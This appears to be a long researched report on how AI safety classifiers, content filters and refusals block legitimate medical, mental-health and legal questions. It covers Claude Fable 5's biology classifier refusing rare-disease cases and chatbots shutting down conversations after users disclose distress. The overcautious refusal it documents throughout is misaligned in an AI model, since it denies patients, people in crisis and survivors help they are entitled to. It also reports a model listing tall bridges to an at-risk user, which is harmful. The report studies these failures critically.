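| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 | 54 |
| MME | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| HMS | 82 | 40 | 42 |
| Total | 1,115 | 1,011 | 104 |

The refused RAMEDIS cases that the researchers reviewed mostly involved severe metabolic disorders that children are born with, such as phenylketonuria. The HMS cases that Fable 5 answered mostly involved autoimmune diseases in adults, such as lupus.

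The correction changes what the pattern means, because the type of disease made little difference under the original prompt. Fable 5 refused all 82 of the HMS cases in the table. Only seven cases in the entire benchmark were not refused, so even if all seven came from HMS, it refused at least 92% of that collection. The type of disease mattered much more after the wording changed, when about half of the HMS cases got through but almost none of the RAMEDIS cases did.

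The researchers also ruled out a link with symptoms coded as signs of early death, because Fable 5 refused 100% of the cases with such a code and 98.6% of those without one. But too few cases got through for that comparison to rule out much. All seven that got through were among the 501 cases without the code, which would happen by chance only about once in 300 tries. The code could still be a stand-in for the type of disease, since most of the childhood metabolic cases had it.

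### Why the study saw no fallback

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, if a question set off the classifier, Opus 4.8 would answer it instead and the user would be told about the switch. Okonkwo and colleagues checked for this switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback, by looking at the model name included in each response. The name was Fable 5 in all 1,945 refusals, so they concluded that the requests had not gone to another model.

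The team was right about its own requests, but the result can be explained by how it accessed the model. It used Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Developers using the API had to ask for the fallback, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and the paper doesn't mention doing so. Without the fallback, a refused request normally comes back empty and under Fable 5's name, which is what the study recorded. Documentation from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same behaviour in its own testing software.

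Anthropic's apps make the switch automatically, so someone who typed one of these symptom lists into the Claude app in July would probably have got an answer from Opus 4.8. In the study, Opus 4.8 listed the correct disease first in 27% of the rare-disease cases and among its ten suggestions in 57%. Being switched to a weaker model is a much smaller loss than getting no answer.

Someone using another company's health app depended on how its developers had set it up. Another test, run by the testing firm Vals AI, shows how much the fallback setting can matter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the fallback switched on. The score fell to 56% when refusals counted as failures.

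The researchers also had to infer the cause of the refusals from which questions Fable 5 refused. Anthropic's API usually returns a category with each refusal, such as "bio" for biology, but they don't report recording it. They noted that routine medical questions are nothing like Anthropic's main example of the danger, designing viruses, and left open whether some other mechanism was responsible.

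The biology classifier is still by far the most likely cause. The launch announcement gives the virus example but also says that "most requests related to biology and chemistry" would go to Opus 4.8. An Anthropic guide for developers lists laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms among the content that triggers the classifier, which fits the refusals of basic science better than those of symptom lists. Recording the category would have largely settled the question.

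Anthropic also reported at launch that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The researchers contrast this with the much higher rates they found, but both figures can be true. Anthropic's average includes people who are writing code or planning a holiday, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards intervene when people ask medical questions. The average for all health sites in the 2002 web-filter tests had the same weakness.

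### Symptom lists and patients

No patient wrote these prompts. The RareBench prompts were lists of clinical terms followed by a request for ten diagnoses. A parent would be more likely to describe what happened, give the child's age, report what the doctor said, and ask one question about it. The researchers also sent each question only once and without a system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to a model about its product and users. A system prompt for a children's hospital might or might not have made the classifier more lenient.

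The single rewording removed the physician from the prompt but didn't add a patient, so it can't show how Fable 5 would have treated someone who wrote "I have these symptoms", a claim the service could not check anyway. The 3% refusal rate on clinical exam questions suggests that ordinary medical questions passed much more often than the symptom lists, but these were also exam questions rather than messages from patients.

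The evidence that the classifier stopped ordinary users is stronger. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that people would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms or lab results, which implies that such questions had been triggering the classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had complained about how harmless requests were handled and that some sessions had stopped partway through a task. Neither source gives the number of people affected.

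The study establishes that removing identifiers cannot prevent this kind of block, because the blocked prompts contained none. To get a symptom list past the classifier by masking, a service would have to hide the symptoms, which would remove the information needed for a diagnosis.

### The case for a broad biology filter

Fable 5 is a restricted version of a model that Anthropic had recently considered too dangerous for the public. Less than three months before the release, only a handful of organisations had access to a model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's tests had found that it could give someone trying to make biological weapons abilities they could not get elsewhere.

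In one test, the model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless kind used to carry gene therapies into cells. The model outperformed specialised software without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a better treatment or a dangerous virus.

A classifier can't easily tell legitimate biology research from misuse by the text of a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which researchers make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. People with bad intentions can also present their work as ordinary research. The physician Céline Gounder describes a later Anthropic report on five worrying cases, all involving scientists (Gounder (2026),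 in *Anthropic report*).

This argument is stronger than the privacy argument for blocking self-disclosure. A filter that rejects someone's own phone number mainly protects the person it blocks, while the biology classifier is meant to protect everyone else, since a dangerous answer can harm them even if the conversation is private.

But the argument applies to very few of the people who ask about health. Anthropic doesn't claim that a list of a child's symptoms would help anyone build a weapon. It said it blocked nearly all biology because it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to tell such questions from dangerous ones, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The fallback made this a reasonable tradeoff for people using the Claude app, who still had a good model to ask, but a worse one for anyone whose health app returned an empty answer.

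Such broad blocking is unusual compared with other models. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark the HealMed Research Team published in August, counts refusals on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. The count covers four models, each of which gave 3,600 answers.

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 0.03% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00% |

Those rates amount to 19 refusals in 14,400 answers. GPT-4o gave 16 of them, 14 in Swahili or Zulu. The team counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and offered nothing useful.

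The count doesn't include any Claude model, and the questions differ from those Okonkwo and colleagues used, so it can't measure the effect of Anthropic's classifier. Opus 4.8 is a better comparison because it received the same questions as Fable 5. Anthropic had long used classifiers on its models to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Opus 4.8 still answered every rare-disease case, so some protection against weapons is possible without refusing patients. Anthropic says narrow protection was no longer enough for a model as capable as Fable 5.

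### From the August update to Fable 5.2

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version reduced fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, along with questions that are very probably harmless but too close to restricted topics. The fallback model for biology also changed to the newer Opus 5.

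It is unclear from the announcement how many of the remaining fallbacks are wrongful blocks. If the update mostly removed fallbacks on everyday health questions, few wrongful blocks may be left. But the 85% figure covers all biology questions, so patients with unusual conditions may have gained less than people asking about a cholesterol test. The July study tested the old classifier, so resending its 1,122 rare-disease cases would be an easy way to find out how much has changed for these patients.

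Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, but it has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Questions that set off the biology classifier still go to Opus 5, and developers still have to set up the fallback themselves, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms. The basic arrangement is the same as in June, but the classifier is more precise and the substitute model is better.

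*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Opus 5 does not pass biology questions on to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. A patient whose question is passed from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5 should therefore usually get an answer, though Opus 5 has its own safety checks.

Developers can now arrange this more easily than in June, by choosing a default setting that sends each refused request to the model Anthropic recommends, according to the November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Wrongful blocks can also now cost them money. In June, a request that the classifier stopped before any output was free, but Anthropic now charges for it if the category is biology, to discourage people from probing the safeguards on a large scale. Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that it measures few false positives in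 this category, but it doesn't publish the number.

Researchers in the life sciences can apply for fewer classifier restrictions through Anthropic's verification programme, which the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as open to vetted organisations. A parent researching their child's metabolic disorder at home would be unlikely to qualify.

### Assistants that ask for medical records

While the biology classifier was blocking some medical questions, AI companies were inviting people to share detailed health data. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. It can explain test results and help people prepare for appointments. Anthropic announced similar connections the same month for paying Claude subscribers in the United States.

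A filter that blocked personal data would make these products useless, because a medical record usually includes a name, a date of birth and a patient number. Instead, the companies limit what happens to the data. Both promised not to train their models on it. OpenAI stores health conversations and memories separately from a user's other chats, and Anthropic requires users to opt in and lets them disconnect their records at any time. American health-privacy rules generally don't cover apps that patients choose to send their own records to, so these protections depend largely on the companies keeping their promises.

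Anthropic's safety measures reduce privacy by requiring it to keep conversations with Fable models for 30 days by default, so that it can look for misuse. At launch, the company said it would log every time staff read this data, use it only for safety, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some business customers can avoid the requirement. For everyone else, a medical question sent to Fable is stored for about a month, even if a different model answers it.

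Connected records can also set off the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it checks everything the model reads, including files, saved memories and connected services. A line in an old genetic report could set it off even when the user asks only a simple question about their cholesterol. Anthropic says editing the message often helps, but here the trigger would be in the report.

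## People in distress whose disclosure ends the conversation

Some services also check messages for signs of suicide or self-harm. Masking names and numbers doesn't help here, just as it didn't with Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, because the subject itself triggers the response. Suppose someone sends this invented message:

> My brother died in March and I've been off work since. Some nights I wish I wouldn't wake up. How do I tell my wife how bad it's got?

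A classifier, or the model itself, may treat the second sentence as a crisis. The service can then end the conversation, send a fixed message, or answer and add a crisis line number. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) gives two typical fixed messages, "I can't continue this conversation" and "If you are in crisis, please call 988" (the American crisis line). Neither would answer the writer, who is asking how to get help from another person.

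People who disclose abuse or trauma may get similar replies, but most of the research is about depression and suicidal thoughts.

### Chatbots that stopped in 2023

An early test found that chatbots often ended the conversation in response to messages expressing distress. In *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression*, Heston (2023) tested 25 free counselling chatbots on the website FlowGPT, all running on ChatGPT-3.5. Heston sent each chatbot two scripts of increasingly worrying messages, continuing regardless of its replies. One script had four messages, starting with "I am depressed" and ending with a hint at an overdose. The other turned the nine items of a standard depression questionnaire into statements, ending with one about self-harm or being better off dead.

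The chatbots typically suggested human help partway through the conversation and shut it down at the last message. Only two gave a suicide hotline at shutdown. The shutdown messages were so alike that Heston suspected ChatGPT's own safeguards had produced them.

Heston concluded that the chatbots were too slow to insist on human help. But only the last message in each script pointed to suicide, so the typical chatbot stopped as soon as the user disclosed it. Most users would then have had no conversation and no number to call. In 22 of the 25 chatbots, users could resume the conversation by going back to the milder messages and no longer mentioning suicide.

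### Nineteen interviews from 2024

The best-known accounts of how these interruptions feel come from *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024). Between January and March 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 people about using AI chatbots for their mental health. They advertised on user forums, on LinkedIn and at King's College London, and accepted only people who had held at least three such conversations of 20 minutes or more. The participants were 12 men and 7 women aged 17 to 60, from eight countries. Most used Pi, a chatbot from Inflection.

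Most described the chatbot as kind, patient and always available, and a majority said its safety responses had disrupted this. Li, who was 18, said of being rejected after showing strong emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna told a chatbot that she had already called the local crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept repeating that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person. People whose eating-disorder posts were replaced with a helpline number had reacted similarly.

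A.D. had a message flagged without knowing why and began to avoid subjects that might trigger another flag. This is unpleasant, and it is also a safety problem because a user who learns which words to avoid gives the chatbot fewer signs of danger.

The interviews show that a safety message can feel like a rejection, but not how often it does. They leave out anyone who did not survive a crisis, and someone who was cut off in their first conversation and never came back would not have qualified for the study. Most participants were well educated and had milder conditions. Interviews also can't show whether an unwelcome message still led someone to get help, or what would have happened if the chatbot had kept talking.

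The same selection affects larger studies. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, surveyed 270 people who used ChatGPT for emotional support. Only one rated it not helpful at all, but they had excluded anyone who had used it this way only once or twice.

Later papers add less evidence than they appear to. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* coins the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a sudden refusal can cause, but the user reactions it quotes come from Siddals and colleagues. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review of 79 studies by Wang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), says in one sentence that models have abruptly ended high-risk conversations and left users feeling abandoned. It cites only a paper about software that detects mental health problems, which is an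 unlikely source of evidence about users' feelings.

### What users complained about in 2026

More recent surveys suggest that being cut off is not among users' most common complaints. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 349 people in Belgium who had used chatbots for this purpose. Three of the 73 students (4.1%) and 30 of the 276 members of the general public (11%) reported negative experiences. They mainly mentioned feeling misunderstood, getting insincere flattery or wrong information, having unwanted topics keep returning, and experiencing bad effects in real life.

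Sudden endings may have become rare by then, or few of these people may have been in crisis. Only one person listed suicide prevention as a use in a write-in answer. Some who felt misunderstood may also have been thinking of a safety message. Like the earlier studies, the survey reached people who had volunteered to talk about their use of chatbots.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 users about refusals, and 13 had met one while seeking mental health support. Their broad definition of refusal included replies that steered the conversation elsewhere. The users and 21 mental health professionals then rated the psychological impact of refusals described in the news or on Reddit, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for short-term impact and 4.07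 for long-term impact.

The respondents thought these refusals were slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral in the long run. These ratings are milder than the interviews might suggest, particularly since most of the scenarios came from people describing bad experiences. But individual ratings varied widely, and the long-term ratings were predictions about other people's cases.

### How the wording of a refusal changes reactions

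A refusal can be a bare "no" or come with a reason or an alternative. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared these in an experiment with 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings in all. Participants saw neutral questions, such as how vaccines work, and imagined asking them for either a harmless or a harmful reason. They then rated a prepared response of one of five types:

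| Response | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer, deliberately vague | 3.96 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with related information | 2.59 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.70 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

These are average scores out of 7, calculated from the study's regression results. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, compared with 0.04% for the user's motive. The motive did change how refusals compared with full answers. After adjusting for whether the response suited the motive, a partial answer scored 0.76 points lower than a full one for helpfulness when the imagined motive was harmless, and 2.08 points lower when it was harmful.

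The experiment tested reactions to refusals in general, and none of its questions came from someone in crisis. The motives were role-played, and each exchange lasted one turn. The results give some reason to avoid a bare refusal, but they can't show which wording is safest for someone who is suicidal.

Partial answers, the kind of refusal that participants rated highest in a study by Zheng and colleagues, would also be a poor choice in a crisis. The researchers defined them as vague answers given without telling the user that anything was left out. Participants still rated them the most transparent of the four kinds of refusal, so the ratings don't reliably measure honesty. Someone in danger needs to be told plainly what the chatbot won't do and who else can help.

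### Missed crises and lawsuits

The strongest reason for stopping the conversation is that continuing can do much more harm than a rejection. Many people are at risk. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

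Older models often responded badly to such users. In research covered by the 2025 review, chatbots correctly flagged only 56.6% of messages about self-harm, and more than 38% of the replies were unhelpful or misleading. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, two therapists acted out 12 scenarios about suicide or substance use with an avatar running on GPT-4o. 29% of the conversations contained problematic replies, and 12.5% were rated highly critical. If each therapist played every scenario once, those figures represent 7 and 3 of 24 conversations. A sample that small can't give a reliable rate, but it does show that the danger was real.

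A hard stop would have prevented only some of these failures, because the system has to recognise a crisis before it can stop. Ajmani and colleagues describe a test in which a user mentioned losing their job and asked about tall bridges in New York, and GPT-4o listed some. A rule to end conversations about suicide would not have helped, because the model had apparently failed to detect the risk.

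More sensitive detection would catch more hints but also flag more people who are not in danger. Wang and colleagues warn that false alarms can distress users, damage their trust and take up the time of scarce professionals. The harm depends largely on what the service does next. A grieving person who is wrongly flagged loses very little if the service adds a crisis number below a full answer, but gets no answer if it closes the conversation. A service can therefore use a more sensitive detector if it keeps talking to the people it flags.

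Courts are now considering what happens when a chatbot keeps talking with someone in distress. In October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

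These are allegations, and Ajmani and colleagues note that it is unclear how common such cases are and what caused them. The suits still give companies a strong incentive to be cautious, because a transcript in which a chatbot went along with someone's plans would be far more damaging in court than one that ended with a hotline number. People who felt abandoned by the hotline message are much less likely to sue, so legal pressure alone may push companies to end conversations too often.

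### Staying in the conversation

By September 2026, most leading models did not end the conversation when a user disclosed distress. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

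Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations the recommendation came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific source of help, which only two of Heston's 25 chatbots had done when they shut down. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but the law doesn't specify what should happen if the user says no.

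At that point the chatbots behaved very differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept going through all ten. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. The user was therefore unlikely to be cut off. However, the test used the models directly, so it would not have detected any filter that a consumer app may use to end conversations.

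A chatbot can keep repeating a referral without responding to the person's situation. After the change of subject, 0.7% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies included a question about the user's safety. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but nearly all their replies while the user was refusing help included a question about safety. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user from getting it. That question would have suited Anna, who had already called a crisis line.

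Staying in the conversation also has a risk. The chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, whereas suicide prevention training teaches laypeople to connect the person with someone else. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped making referrals sooner. Nepal and colleagues don't know why, and they don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. They measured replies to a script, so the study can't show which approach leads more people to get help.

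### From a number to a person

Crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but few people call when a website only shows them the number. A fixed message therefore relies on a step few people take. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or didn't want to burden anyone. They also interviewed 16 experts, who considered human contact essential. The researchers concluded that a chatbot should reduce the immediate danger and help the person prepare to contact someone.

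For the man who wrote about his brother, this could mean asking whether he is safe tonight, giving him the crisis number and helping him work out what to say to his wife. The users and professionals in the study by Tang and colleagues similarly wanted supportive wording, resources that fit the person's situation, and some form of support after a refusal. They also wanted chatbots to explain their limits before anyone confided in them. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on opinions rather than trials.

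A service could also hand the conversation to a trained person. The 2025 review describes systems that combine automatic detection with human oversight, but gives no figures for how users fared afterwards. A handover needs enough staff to respond when people write, which may be in the middle of the night.

A handover to a counsellor could also fail if a filter rejected the user's contact details, as could GOV.UK Chat's planned transfers to support staff. A counsellor needs a phone number to call back, and an ambulance crew needs an address. But the same review cites a proposal for filters that block names and contact details in real time, "especially during emotionally charged interactions". If the filter hid these details only from the model, the counsellor could still call back.

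## Legal and financial help that depends on private facts

Unlike crisis counsellors, housing and debt advisers usually need to learn a lot about someone before they can start helping, because a single date or amount can reverse their advice. The two invented questions below are set in England, where the rules on eviction changed on 1 May 2026.

### An eviction and an old debt

> I rent a flat in Leeds for £800 a month. On 5 October my landlord gave me notice because I owe £2,400. £900 of that is late only because my first universal credit payment for housing hasn't arrived. Will I be evicted?

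Universal credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Under the Renters' Rights Act 2025, a judge has to order an eviction if the tenant owes at least three months' rent both when the landlord gives notice and at the court hearing. This tenant owes exactly three months' rent, but the law ignores rent that is unpaid only because a universal credit housing payment hasn't arrived, so the debt that counts is £1,500. The landlord could still seek an eviction on other grounds, but the judge could then refuse, or let the tenant stay and pay off the arrears.

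| Fact removed | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| The late benefit payment | The tenant seems to owe the full three months, so eviction looks certain |
| The rent or the debt | The model can't tell whether the arrears reach three months |
| The date of the notice | The older rules might apply, which set the limit at two months and made no allowance for late benefits |
| Leeds | The model can't tell whether English law applies |

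The tenant also didn't say whether the landlord lives in the flat and shares the kitchen. A good assistant would ask, because if so, the tenant is probably a lodger, and a landlord can usually evict a lodger without going to court.

> A debt collector wants £6,200 for an old credit card. The card was in my name, though my ex-husband did most of the spending. I last paid in March 2018 and haven't been in touch with the lender since. Do I have to pay?

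A lender in England generally has six years to sue over a card debt. The period usually starts when the lender's formal default notice expires, some months after the missed payments. If the period hasn't already ended, a payment or a signed written admission to the lender restarts it. This debt is probably too old to enforce, unless a court ruled on it in time. If the last payment had been in March 2022, the lender could still sue, and following the common advice to offer a few pounds a month would give the lender another six years. Without the date, a model would have to guess which situation applied.

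The writer also owes what the ex-husband spent, because the card was in the writer's name. If it had been in his name, with the writer as an extra cardholder, only he would owe the money. The amount matters if the lender can still sue, because people with debts of up to £50,000, few assets and little spare income can apply for a debt relief order, which normally cancels the debts after a year.

Neither message contains a name, phone number or account number, so a filter that checked only for those would let both through. A broader filter might block one or both. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has a category for private dates, which could include the date of the last payment, and some detectors flag locations. Masking by relevance, as in PII-Bench, would keep these facts only if the system already had the rules on eviction and old debts.

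People who ask for help often don't know the rules. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) suggests that cheap public tools could help people recognise that they have a legal problem. Someone who doesn't yet recognise this can't judge which details to leave out, so if they are told to omit personal information, they may leave out the fact that decides the case.

The outcome of a criminal case can depend on a very private fact. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. One described a client who grew up with a father who beat the client's mother. A judge who knows this can lower the client's sentencing range from 5–10 years to 3–5 years.

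### Services that let people explain

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that advised 2.8 million people in England and Wales in 2024, has an AI tool called Caddy that clients never use directly. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, the client explains the problem to an adviser, who puts a question to Caddy. Caddy searches trusted sources and drafts an answer, a supervisor approves or rejects the draft, and the adviser explains the result to the client.

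In this arrangement, the adviser decides which of the client's details to share. An adviser can leave out the client's name but keep the date of the notice, a kind of judgment that software handles badly. The published descriptions of Caddy don't say whether advisers have to leave names out. Caddy runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to *Building Caddy* (2025) by SCVO, the membership body for Scottish charities, so the question does reach an outside company's model.

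In a six-office pilot of the Caddy software, supervisors approved 80% of its answers, and the time to get an answer fell from about ten minutes to four. DSIT's *Caddy*, a page from the British government's technology department, cites a randomised trial and reports that advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem. Supervisors checked the answers, so these results don't show how well Caddy would do if clients used it alone. That may matter soon, because the team has considered turning a bank of checked answers into a chatbot for the public. In the pilot, vague or incomplete questions also got worse answers. The pilot didn't test questions with personal facts removed, but many of those would be incomplete.

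Clients of the local charity that built Caddy can speak freely to an adviser, but they leave a longer record than users of GOV.UK Chat. The charity keeps advice records for six years and may disclose them under a court order, according to the Citizens Advice SORT Group's *Privacy Policy*. GOV.UK Chat stores tax and benefits questions for 12 months.

Beagle+, a chatbot from the People's Law School in British Columbia, answers the public directly, using an OpenAI model and the school's legal guides. The school's *Our AI chatbot just got a lot smarter* (2024) quotes early users. One asked how much severance pay was due after 19 years of service. The legal minimum in the province stops rising at eight weeks' pay, but courts often award much more and take the worker's age into account. A filter that blocked ages, as Amazon's can, would make that question harder to answer. Another user had paid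 $4,000 for a car that died after two days. At the time, the province's online tribunal heard claims of up to $5,000, so the price also determined where the buyer could take the case.

People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) reports that the school tested seven versions of the chatbot Beagle+ on 42 difficult questions from real people. Three lawyers rated the answers for safety and value. The first version gave 35 safe answers and one very valuable one. The last gave 41 safe answers and 25 very valuable ones, but the lawyers rated its one other answer very unsafe. The developers used the same questions throughout, so they may have tuned the chatbot to the test.

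The school took many of its test questions from saved conversations with an earlier version of Beagle. Staff still review conversations, using monitoring software mentioned in People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice*. Testing and review are the main practical reasons to keep some record of what people ask, and they apply equally to a record with the names masked.

Citizens Advice Scotland runs a chatbot for debt help on its Money Talk Plus website. Users can type whatever they like, but Citizens Advice Scotland's *Privacy Notice* (2025) encourages them to include only what is relevant to their question. The service deletes the chat after three months if the person doesn't get in touch again. If they do, it can keep the data for up to seven years after the last contact. It may also use their contact details to arrange a call with a specialist adviser.

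National Debtline, another British debt service, uses AI to draft letters summarising the advice clients receive from an adviser. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, explains that these letters were often too generic to help people act. The charity behind the service developed a model with call transcripts and client records so that each letter would reflect what the client had said. The model produced more than 500 letters in two pilots. Advisers could send over 45% unchanged, and another 47% needed less than three minutes of editing. The pilots measured advisers' opinions of the letters, not whether clients followed them, but they show a debt charity adding personal facts to improve its advice.

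Some courts have also built assistants. Alaska's court system developed one for people settling a dead relative's estate, where family ties largely decide who inherits if there is no will. Court staff can explain procedure but can't advise either side, and a court's chatbot has the same limit, so it needs fewer private facts than an adviser does. The type of case and the date the papers arrived can be enough. It would need a case number only if it could look up the file.

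None of these services has published how many people a filter has turned away. The published accounts of Caddy, Beagle+ and Money Talk Plus don't mention a personal-data filter, so the number may be zero for them.

### Accounts of assault and injury

Legal work often involves descriptions of violence, which can trigger a topic classifier. *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an app that let rape survivors write down what had happened and turned each account into a structured report for police, lawyers or therapists. According to the post, the app worked until a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro began refusing the accounts or returning boilerplate, even with every adjustable filter switched off.

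If that is right, the refusals may have come from the model itself or from a filter that customers can't adjust. The post gives no example of a refused account and no count of the people affected. Another forum user replied that preview models were for testing, not live services. That is a fair criticism of the developer's planning, but it didn't help a survivor who was partway through a statement.

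*Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026) is a complaint about Microsoft's cloud service, written on behalf of a forensic engineering firm whose assistant searched old case files. When staff looked up forklift accidents, the violence filter cut off the answer. The forum moderator, who had also answered Rehman's complaint about phone numbers, said this was expected and that ordinary customers couldn't fully switch off the filter, even to analyse legal cases.

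The firm may have accidentally made the problem worse by setting the filter to "LOW". In Microsoft's documentation, the strictest filter is one that acts on everything from low severity upwards. If the firm chose that setting, a looser one might have let the accident reports through, but this isn't confirmed in the post or the reply. The moderator suggested summarising the reports before the model saw them, or sending only facts such as the type of equipment. That might work for a list of forklift accidents, but a lawyer preparing an assault case needs to know who did what and in what order.

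Microsoft, which sells such a filter, provides better evidence that they hinder legitimate work. It now lets employers give staff a switch that turns off Copilot's filter for sexual material, violence, hate speech and self-harm during a single conversation. The company lists law enforcement and legal review among the uses, and says the switch lets people analyse material that was "previously blocked". CaseMark, which sells software for summarising legal documents, says it had to get standard filters removed before it could properly summarise material about sexual assault. This is a marketing claim, but it is consistent with Microsoft's decision to offer the switch.

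Both solutions are for professionals. A lawyer's employer can turn on the setting or buy the specialist software, but someone writing at home about abuse by a partner has no administrator to ask. That person may also need the help more, because a first written account can shape a later police interview or application for a protective order.

### When the other side reads the conversation

The strongest legal reason for caution is that an opponent may be able to use what someone tells a chatbot. In November 2025 FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Heppner already had a lawyer and knew he was the target of an investigation. On his own initiative, he had used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence, and he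 later shared the results with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read the documents.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the claim. The conversations weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect them, train its models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found the purpose of the conversations a closer question, since Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But the lawyers hadn't asked him to use Claude, and the documents couldn't become privileged just because he later shared them with the lawyers.

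Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects preparation for a court case. Rakoff rejected this because the lawyers hadn't requested the documents, and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner created them. Heppner's lawyers also said he had typed in some information from them. Rakoff held in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, sharing it with Claude had ended the protection. So someone who pastes their own lawyer's letter into a public chatbot to get a plainer version could lose the letter's protection.

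The ruling comes from one trial court and doesn't bind other judges. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other open questions, such as whether a private AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the outcome. It also contrasts the ruling with one from a federal court in Michigan, which had protected the ChatGPT material of a civil litigant who had no lawyer. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* dates the Michigan decision to a week before Rakoff's.

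The Michigan case is closer to the situation of many people who ask chatbots about evictions and debts, because they often represent themselves too. American federal rules for civil cases protect material prepared for a lawsuit by the parties themselves as well as by their lawyers. But most eviction and debt cases are in state courts, which have their own rules, so these users can't count on the same protection.

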